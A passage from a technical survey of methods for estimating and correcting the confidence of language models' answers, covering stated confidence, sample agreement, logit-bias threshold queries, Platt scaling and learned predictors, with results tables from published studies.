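The advantage also depended on the model. With one guess, ECE on SciQ was higher than with sampling for both Claude 1 (0.265 against 0.216) and Claude 2 (0.204 against 0.181). With four guesses, it was lower than with sampling for both models.

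### High and coarse scores

Xiong and colleagues got much worse results when they asked models for one answer and one confidence per question, using eight sets of questions that included mathematics, professional law and business ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551, barely better than chance.

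A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in every one. The ECE was 0.064, the difference between 100% and 93.6%, but the AUROC was 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence. If GPT-4 had stated 100% confidence on harder questions and got 70% right, the ECE would have been 0.30.

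Better prompts helped with calibration more than with finding errors. Self-probing gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, but the AUROC stayed fairly close to 0.5. Small models' stated confidence is more extreme. Instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

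Even when the scores vary, they may take only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with and without reasoning.

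Coarse scores leave the user with few possible thresholds. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. A user who wanted at least 98% had to move to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. There was no threshold in between because the extra answers all had the same stated confidence.

Coarse scores can also mislead researchers who compare methods. Researchers often measure the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and coarse scores produce only a few points on this curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives a method credit for thresholds that no user could choose, so Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend joining them with steps instead. In their tests of five methods on Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines and last with steps.

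One remedy for coarse scores is to weight each possible digit of the stated number by its token probability, but these probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. Averaging the stated confidence over four replies requires only their text. This reduced the share of answers whose confidence was one of the five most common values from 92% to 45%, and raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.661 to 0.678.

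### Combining stated confidence with repeated answers

Someone who already pays for repeated answers can ask for a confidence with each of them at little extra cost. Xiong and colleagues propose two ways to combine the results. Avg-Conf weights each reply by its stated confidence:

Avg-Conf(A) = Σ confidence of replies that answer A / Σ confidence of all replies

Suppose three replies answer A with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and two answer B with 60% and 50%. Agreement on A is 0.60, but Avg-Conf is 260/370 = 0.70. If all five replies had stated the same confidence, Avg-Conf would equal agreement. A weakness of both measures is that they equal 1 whenever all the replies give the same answer, even if each states a confidence of only 50%.

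Pair-Rank ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order of the guesses. The model gives several guesses in each reply, from most to least likely. The method then looks for probabilities P that add up to 1 and best explain the observed order, by minimising

−Σ log [P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))]

where the sum runs over every reply and every pair of answers in which u ranks above v. An answer that a reply leaves out counts as ranking below those it includes. With only two answers, if A ranks above B in four replies out of five, P(A) is 0.8. If A comes first in every reply, minimising the formula pushes P(A) towards 1.

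Xiong and colleagues tested both methods on six sets of questions with five replies per question from GPT-4.

| | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.115 | 0.669 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 |

(The paper prints an average ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, but its six individual results average 0.115.)

Pair-Rank improved calibration, with an ECE between 0.028 on sports questions and 0.153 on professional law, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets. On GSM8K, however, its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, so its average AUROC was no better than that of agreement. Xiong and colleagues recommend combining either method with a request for several guesses, but these averages support Pair-Rank more strongly.

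### Asking separately about each alternative

When a model gives several guesses in one reply, it can easily make their probabilities add up to 1, whether or not it has any basis for them. Asking about each guess separately can reveal contradictions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan. It might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that he was born in 1990, even though the probabilities of two different birth years cannot add up to more than 1.

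Their method, DINCO, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, corrects for this. The model lists alternative answers and states its confidence in each one separately. If c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cⱼ the confidence in alternative j, then

Normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)

The weight wⱼ is lower if the alternative repeats another one or does not contradict the main answer. A small language model judges both conditions. DINCO then averages this normalised confidence with the agreement among repeated answers.

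Suppose a model states 90% for its main answer and 60% and 50% for two alternatives that both have full weight. The total is 2.0, so the normalised confidence is 0.45. If three of five repeated answers match the main one, agreement is 0.60 and the DINCO score is 0.525.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested closed models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for frontier models. DINCO used five samples and five alternatives, while agreement used ten samples.

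| | GPT-4.1: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses in one reply | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.566 |
| Agreement | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |
| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.762 |

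The text-only version had a lower ECE than agreement for both models but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, the two effects nearly cancelled out in the Brier score. Agreement would be better for choosing which of GPT-4.1's answers to check.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also report that DINCO with ten requests beat agreement among 100 samples. That test used the open model Qwen3-8B and its token probabilities, so users of text-only interfaces may not see the same gain.

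### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

Tian and colleagues favour stated confidence, while Lyu and colleagues favour sample consistency. Both studies tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and they compared essentially the same two methods, since Tian and colleagues' "model probability" is an agreement score. But the studies differed in several other ways.

| | Tian and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Tested separately? |
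|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Mathematics, multi-step questions, planning, family relationships | Partly |
| Request for confidence | Mostly in the same reply, with up to four guesses | Follow-up question about one answer and its reasoning | Yes, on GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Samples per question | 10 | 40 for each prompting style | Yes, on GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Temperature | Provider's default, which is 1 for OpenAI | 0.4 | No |
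| Main measure | ECE | Brier score | Partly |

The number of samples probably matters little, because both studies found that extra samples soon stop helping.

How the model is asked for its confidence seems to matter more. Lyu and colleagues showed the model its most common answer with one chain of reasoning and asked how confident it was. When Tian and colleagues waited until a second turn to ask GPT-3.5-turbo for its confidence, stated confidence lost most of its advantage over sampling. With one guess and no reasoning, it was only slightly better than sampling on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and clearly worse on SciQ, with an ECE of 0.340 against 0.256. Lyu and colleagues never tried the format that worked best for Tian and colleagues, in which the model gives several guesses and its confidence in a single reply.

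Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five sets of questions covering different tasks. They compared asking for several guesses in one reply with measuring agreement among five answers.

| | ECE, several guesses | ECE, agreement | AUROC, several guesses | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Date understanding | 0.261 | 0.170 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
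| StrategyQA | 0.140 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.124 | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.178 | 0.187 | 0.652 | 0.730 |

Agreement has the higher average AUROC mainly because of GSM8K. Without it, the averages are 0.669 for several guesses and 0.681 for agreement. Sampling suits arithmetic because there are many possible mistakes, and they usually lead to different numbers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong replies always agree. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the model wrote out its reasoning only for the agreement score.

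Lyu and colleagues' result for GPT-4, however, comes mostly from two datasets outside mathematics, sports plausibility and robot planning. Their best consistency score, the gap between the two most common answers, beat stated phrases by an average of 0.040 in Brier score across nine datasets, and these two account for about nine tenths of that difference. On the other seven, the methods were almost equal, at 0.131 for consistency and 0.136 for stated phrases. The robot planning set has only 103 questions but counts as much in the average as sets with more than a thousand. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same two datasets account for about two thirds of the advantage.

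Stated confidence is not always better on factual questions either. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests on SimpleQA, agreement was better than several stated guesses on all three measures, for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used newer models and harder questions than Tian and colleagues did, so it is unclear which difference changed the result.

Neither study varied the temperature. Lyu and colleagues used a low setting, which probably made agreement between samples more overconfident, so it is unlikely to explain why sampling did better. The choice of measure does not settle which method is better either. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier scores in Tian and colleagues' study were slightly better for sampling on TriviaQA (0.077 against 0.084 for one stated guess) but better for stated confidence on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

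Anyone choosing between the methods should therefore test both on labelled questions like those the model will answer in use. For a fair comparison, they would ask the model for several guesses in one reply and also draw 10 to 20 samples at the temperature they plan to use.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

Tian and colleagues found that written reasoning did not noticeably improve GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence. The results for a model trained to reason are more encouraging. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

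Without reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while the average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%. On factual questions, longer reasoning improved the AUROC without improving accuracy, so the AUROC gain did not come only from answering more questions correctly.

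Sampling was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones when both methods used about 220 tokens per question. Semantic entropy from ten direct answers had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence after reasoning. The difference was smaller on factual questions (0.89 versus 0.84). But the reasoned answers were right 55% of the time, compared with only 37% for the most common direct answers, so many users would prefer to let the model reason.

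Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning text to a second model, which predicted very similar confidences from that text alone. They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and has to explore alternative answers before it can report one. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one model. The probes described earlier predict correctness from the internal states of other open models, so such information can exist without appearing in the stated number.

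Users of closed models can usually choose how much the model reasons, but more reasoning does not always improve its confidence estimates. On *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then changed little at high effort (0.121).

### Results for recent models

Newer models can state well-calibrated confidence on some tasks, but not all newer models do. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367, worse than it would have scored by stating 50% confidence for every answer. Flash-Lite also did worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models.

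Models can be underconfident too. ConfidenceBench includes four-option questions whose answers a model cannot know. Strong models tended to state 25% confidence on these, the chance that a blind guess is right, but they guessed right far more often.

On mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Weaker models' stated confidence was often wrong by 70 to 90 percentage points. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. At filling gaps in proofs, Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3 but got only 41% right.

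*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the immediate predecessors of the GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 models. In the study's "clean" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Chance could move that accuracy by about 7 points either way, less than half the gap. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Its confidence scores were also more spread out. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers scores in the top range, so a user has little basis for deciding which to check.

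## Testing hidden probabilities with token biases

Some interfaces hide token probabilities but let the user add a bias to a token's logit before the software chooses the next token. With a well-chosen bias, a one-token answer shows whether the hidden probability is above or below a given value.

### How a bias becomes a threshold

Suppose a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model replies with one of two labels. Let z₊ be the logit of the label for "true" and z₋ the logit of the label for "false". Counting only these two labels, the hidden probability of "true" is

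p = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

which rearranges to

log(p / (1 − p)) = z₊ − z₋

At a temperature of zero, the software always outputs the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding. To test whether p is at least t, the user adds this bias to the label for "true":

bias = −log(t / (1 − t))

The model then outputs "true" when z₊ + bias ≥ z₋, which means

log(p / (1 − p)) ≥ log(t / (1 − t))

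Since log(p / (1 − p)) rises with p, this condition holds exactly when p ≥ t.

Suppose the hidden probability p is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.80. The difference between the logits is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847, and the bias is −log(0.80/0.20) = −1.386. The biased difference is −0.539, so the model outputs "false", and the user learns that p is below 0.80. With a threshold of 0.60, the bias is −0.405 and the biased difference is 0.442, so the model outputs "true".

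A model might also start its reply with a word other than the two labels. Plaud and colleagues prevent this by adding 50 to the logits of both labels, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Each label has to be a single token, and according to OpenAI's help page on token biases, a leading space or a capital letter can change how text splits into tokens.

### Recovering a probability by binary search

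A user who wants the probability itself can repeat the question with different thresholds. If p is 0.70, the model outputs "true" at a threshold of 0.5, "false" at 0.75, and "true" at 0.625 and 0.6875. These four queries place p between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further query halves the interval, and seven queries narrow it to less than one percentage point.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of search in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, but their aim was to copy part of a model. With enough logits from enough prompts, an attacker can reconstruct a model's final layer, which turns its internal state into logits. They extracted this layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and with OpenAI's permission.

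Those extractions combined biases with visible log-probabilities, so each query could reveal four logits. With biases alone, simple binary search takes about ten queries per logit, and a version that biases many tokens at once takes 3.7.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI then stopped biases from changing the log-probabilities its interface returns, and Google changed its interface to block the attack or make it more expensive. These changes are direct evidence that providers have restricted access to prevent copying, though they came before the restrictions on reasoning models.

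OpenAI's change did not stop binary search, which needs only biases and the output token. Carlini and colleagues suggest two stronger defences: removing biases altogether, or replacing them with a list of banned tokens. Either would also stop threshold queries, because a ban has no adjustable strength.

### Estimating calibration with one query per example

Plaud and colleagues estimate a model's calibration across a whole dataset without needing the probability of each answer. They ask the model one threshold question about each labelled example.

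Their estimate of calibration error resembles the ECE. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals and split the examples at random into M groups, one for the lower boundary of each interval. Every example in a group gets that boundary as its threshold. The share of examples inside an interval is then the share at or above its lower boundary minus the share at or above its upper boundary. Because the exact probabilities are unknown, the midpoint of the interval, a, stands in for them. Let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let r be 1 if the model outputs "true" and 0 otherwise. The contribution of an interval is

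average of (y − a) × r in the lower boundary's group − average of (y − a) × r in the upper boundary's group

and the estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute contributions.

For example, the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 has a midpoint of 0.7. Suppose there are 200 examples in each group. At the threshold of 0.6, the model outputs "true" for 120 examples, of which 78 are true, so the average is (78 − 0.7 × 120) / 200 = −0.03. At 0.8, it outputs "true" for 70 examples, of which 52 are true, so the average is (52 − 0.7 × 70) / 200 = 0.015. The interval's contribution is the difference, −0.03 − 0.015 = −0.045. About a quarter of the examples lie in this interval, and only about 52% of them are true instead of 70%. The negative contribution means that the model gives "true" too much probability there.

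For the Brier score, each example gets its own random threshold t, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The estimated penalty is

- 2(1 − t) if the statement is true and the model outputs "false",
- 2t if the statement is false and the model outputs "true",
- 0 otherwise.

For a true statement with p = 0.70, a threshold of 0.80 gives a penalty of 0.40, and any threshold up to 0.70 gives 0. The average over all thresholds is 0.09, which equals the Brier penalty (0.70 − 1)². The penalty for a single example can therefore be far from its Brier penalty, but the errors average out over a dataset.

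### The statistical price

These estimates are noisier because a yes-or-no reply carries less information than a probability. When probabilities are visible, the known upper bound on the mean squared error of the ECE is proportional to M/N + 1/M², where M is the number of intervals and N is the number of examples. The first term comes from random noise and the second from treating each interval as a single value. With one threshold query per example, the first term grows to M³/N, because each threshold is tested on only about N/M examples and the noise from all M intervals adds up.

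Choosing the best M for each method gives a bound that shrinks as N^(−2/3) with visible probabilities and as N^(−2/5) with threshold queries. If the errors follow these bounds, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many examples with visible probabilities and 32 times as many with threshold queries. The threshold bound assumes that the share of true statements changes smoothly with p. In simulations, the error shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate for a perfectly calibrated predictor and faster for miscalibrated ones. Plaud and colleagues leave open whether another one-query method could do better.

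Random thresholds affect the Brier score much less. They add at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate, however the model's probabilities are distributed. With 1,000 examples, the extra random error has a standard deviation of at most about 0.018.

### Temperature scaling with one query per example

Ordinary temperature scaling needs the probabilities to find the temperature T that best fits the labels. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by relying on the fact that rescaling never changes the order of probabilities. If a probability p is at least a threshold t, the rescaled p is also at least the rescaled t. The user can therefore ask one threshold question per example, store the replies, and try any number of temperatures without further queries.

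The quantity to minimise is the log-loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label. For one example, the estimate is

log 2 + (q(t) − y)(r − h) / (T × g(t) × t(1 − t))

Here q(t) is the threshold after rescaling, h is 1 if t is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and g(t) is the density from which the user draws thresholds (1 everywhere if the draw is uniform). The best T gives the lowest average over all examples.

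The second term is zero whenever r equals h, so an example helps to choose T only if its threshold falls between 0.5 and the hidden probability. For p = 0.70, a threshold of 0.80 gives log 2, the loss from predicting 50%, at every temperature, while a threshold of 0.60 gives an estimate that depends on T. In a simpler formula without log 2 as a reference point, the estimated loss could fall to zero as T grew, and the fitted temperature could be far too high.

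Log-loss penalizes confident errors without limit, which can make estimates of it very noisy. Plaud and colleagues therefore recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1. On one model and dataset, this cut the typical error of the log-loss estimate from about 1.15 to 0.26. They prove that the estimated loss is right on average at every temperature, but they don't prove that the fitted temperature approaches the best one as the number of examples grows.

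They suggest using the fitted temperature as the interface's own temperature setting. The frequencies of the sampled answers should be better calibrated, but individual answers become less accurate. If the recalibrated probability of "true" is 0.70 and well calibrated, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time and sampling only 58%.

Moving the threshold is more useful for deciding which answers to accept. With a fitted T of 2, a recalibrated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a hidden probability of 0.988, so one query with a bias of −4.39 shows whether "true" reaches 90% after recalibration.

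### Results on four open models

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose real probabilities they could use for comparison. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset and 56,168 true-or-false questions, made by turning each four-option MMLU question into four. They first sent 4,000 real queries with biases, and every reply matched the hidden probability. For the main experiments, they calculated the replies from the known probabilities to save computing time.

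The labels were A and B, and the models favored one letter over the other. Swapping which letter meant "true" changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama, compared with 6 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random for each question so that this effect would average out.

The table shows the ECE calculated from visible probabilities and the typical error (root mean squared error) of four ways to estimate it without them.

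| | ECE | One threshold query | Stated confidence, one query | Four samples | Binary search, four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BoolQ** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| **MMLU** | | | | | |
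| Gemma-2-9B | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.009 | <0.001 |

In five of the eight cases, one threshold query was more accurate than four samples. It did worst on Qwen, whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, so even a few samples estimate them closely. The estimated Brier scores had a typical error below 0.007 in every case.

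Plaud and colleagues used 1,024 of the original questions for temperature scaling. With one query per example, they achieved over 98% of the average improvement possible with visible probabilities. Binary search needed five or six queries per example to do as well.

These comparisons give a lot of weight to saving queries, but many users have few labelled questions and can request several one-token replies to each. Binary search suits these users better because it gives a probability for each answer, and its typical error with eight queries was at most 0.002 in all eight cases. Eight queries for each of 500 labelled questions add up to 4,000 short requests. The one-query method makes more sense when labels are plentiful and requests are expensive or limited.

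### Which closed models qualify

Threshold queries only work if the question has two possible answers, each a single token. Splitting a four-option question into four true-or-false questions meets this condition, but it changes the task, because the four probabilities need not add up to 1. Threshold queries also require greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, the model in the first example would still output "true" about 37% of the time, despite a hidden probability below the threshold.

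The interface has to accept token biases, and the model must answer without hidden reasoning, because a threshold query after reasoning would test only the final token. If the software also applied the biases to the reasoning, adding 50 to A and B would fill the reasoning with those two letters.

These conditions rule out Claude Fable 5.2, which accepts no biases. They also rule out GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason. The remaining candidates from OpenAI fall into two groups:

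- **GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning off.** They accept a temperature of zero, but OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't mention biases, so users have to test them.
- **GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.** These older chat models answer without hidden reasoning and are the likeliest to accept biases. OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

Models in both groups can also return token probabilities, so users can read them directly. These models are useful at most for checking a threshold procedure, since the answer should switch from "true" to "false" as the threshold passes the reported probability.

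The method is most useful when an interface accepts biases but hides probabilities. One developer reports this combination for gpt-5-chat-latest in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. According to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to developers, that model was due to shut down on 23 July 2026, and the GPT-4 version in Lyu and colleagues' study was due to follow on 23 October. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents the combination for a current model.

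## Correcting confidence scores with labelled answers

A user can use labelled answers, which someone has marked right or wrong, to correct confidence scores taken from a model's text. About a hundred are enough to fit a function that turns raw scores into better calibrated ones, but such a function can hardly improve the ranking of the answers. Improving the ranking requires new information, for example from a second model that reads each answer and predicts whether it is right.

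### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The user chooses a and b to fit the labelled answers, usually by maximising the total log-probability of the observed outcomes. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The method starts with the accuracy at each score. Wherever a score has a lower accuracy than the next score down, the method pools the two and gives both their combined accuracy.

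Suppose a model states one of four confidence values for each of 100 labelled answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The best fit for Platt scaling is a = 4.71 and b = −3.58, which lowers the ECE from 0.25 to about 0.05. Isotonic regression lowers it to 0. These results overstate how well both methods work, because they were measured on the same answers used to fit the functions. A fair test needs labelled answers that were not used in the fitting.

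Platt scaling leaves the AUROC at 0.635 because the curve rises as long as a is positive, so the answers stay in the same order. Isotonic regression raises the AUROC to 0.639 because it turns the misordered scores of 0.7 and 0.8 into a tie. On new answers, a tie can also erase a real difference and lower the AUROC. Neither method can separate two answers that had the same raw score.

Temperature scaling also works on stated confidence, but it has only one parameter and cannot move a score across 50%. If a model's stated confidence is 80% on questions it gets right 40% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the score only to just above 50%, while Platt scaling can lower it to 40% because b shifts the whole curve.

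### How many labelled answers to collect

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, tested corrections fitted to only 100 labelled answers. Their system, Pinocchio, is a separate model that reads an answer and estimates the probability that it is right. For four open models whose answers it had not trained on, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.259, which Platt scaling cut to 0.076 and isotonic regression to 0.058. On subject areas left out of training, about 100 labels cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression.

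So 100 labels can remove most of a large calibration error, but these results don't favour either method. In general, Platt scaling is safer with few labels, since it uses all of them to estimate two numbers, whereas isotonic regression estimates a separate accuracy for each step. If a step contains 25 answers and the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of that estimate is about 9 percentage points, and with 100 answers it is still almost 5. With many labels, isotonic regression has the advantage that it can follow relationships that don't fit an S-shaped curve.

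### When the model states a probability for every option

In a classification task, a user can ask the model for the probability of every label, for example 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". The temperature-scaling formula is meant for logits, and *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that applying softmax to probabilities instead moves them closer together. With K labels and a temperature of 1, no result can exceed e / (K − 1 + e), which is 0.73 for two labels and 0.04 for sixty.

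A low temperature can partly undo the squeezing, but the temperature then no longer indicates whether the original probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were too high, yet the best temperature for the squeezed probabilities was 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence.

The solution is to take the logarithm of each stated probability first and use it as the logit:

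corrected pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 2, this turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, whereas scaling the probabilities directly gives 0.60 and 0.40. The formula also makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1, which the stated ones often don't. With sixty labels, only 58% of the distributions from the open model Mixtral added up to 1. A stated probability of 0 has no logarithm, so the software has to replace it with a small positive number.

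Wang and colleagues fitted T on about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples per task. The table shows the ECE before and after the correction.

| | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

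### APRICOT: learning from similar questions

A user with thousands of labelled answers can train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduce one such method, APRICOT, in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. The second model reads only the question and the answer, so the method works with any closed model.

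Ulmer and colleagues tried two kinds of target for the second model. The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the closed model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. To form the groups, a small language model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups questions with similar numbers. If GPT-3.5 gets 7 of 10 questions in a group about rivers right, the second model learns to output 0.7 for all ten. Lin and colleagues set their targets for GPT-3 in much the same way, but they didn't need clustering because they already knew each question's type of arithmetic.

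Ulmer and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTaV3, on about 12,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. CoQA's questions are about a passage that the model can read. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5.

| | TriviaQA: Brier | ECE | AUROC | CoQA: Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
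| APRICOT, right-or-wrong targets | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| APRICOT, group targets | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CoQA, APRICOT was clearly better than GPT-3.5's stated confidence on all three measures. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers better but had a higher ECE. GPT-3.5 answered 85% of those questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.85 would have produced a Brier score of 0.13, almost as good as APRICOT's 0.12.

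APRICOT performed fairly well even when given only the questions, so it partly learns which questions GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong. Adding GPT-3.5's answers improved the results, and adding its written reasoning improved them further.

### Borrowing an open model's probabilities

An existing open model can also show which questions are hard. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) gave GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 70B the same multiple-choice questions. They used the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the two answers differed.

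They present this as an improvement over GPT-4's stated confidence, based on the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. The AUROC, however, barely changed, and the ECE got worse. Mixing the two scores worked better:

| Confidence in GPT-4's answers, average of 12 datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.657 | 0.242 |
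| 99.9% stated confidence, 0.1% Llama 2 | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| 60% stated confidence, 40% Llama 2 | 0.699 | 0.123 |

Mixing a tiny share of Llama 2's probability into GPT-4's stated confidence helps because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of its answers. Llama 2's probability breaks these ties by ranking the questions that are easier for Llama 2 first. The high ECE of Llama 2's probabilities may simply reflect its lower accuracy, 59% compared with GPT-4's 74%. Platt scaling could correct this kind of error.

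The method depends on the two models tending to get the same questions wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.39 between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B got right, but only 0.19 between GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 13B. For GPT-3.5, which was about as accurate as Llama 2 70B, using another model's probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.514 to 0.708, a much larger gain than for GPT-4.

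A related method failed when the models differed more in ability. Hayes and colleagues drew five answers per question from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and counted how many agreed with the answer of a much stronger model. As a predictor of whether the stronger model was correct, this count had an AUROC of 0.466, slightly worse than chance. The test used repeated answers instead of token probabilities, but it suggests that a small open model poorly predicts which hard questions a frontier model will get right.

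### Pinocchio: one predictor for many models

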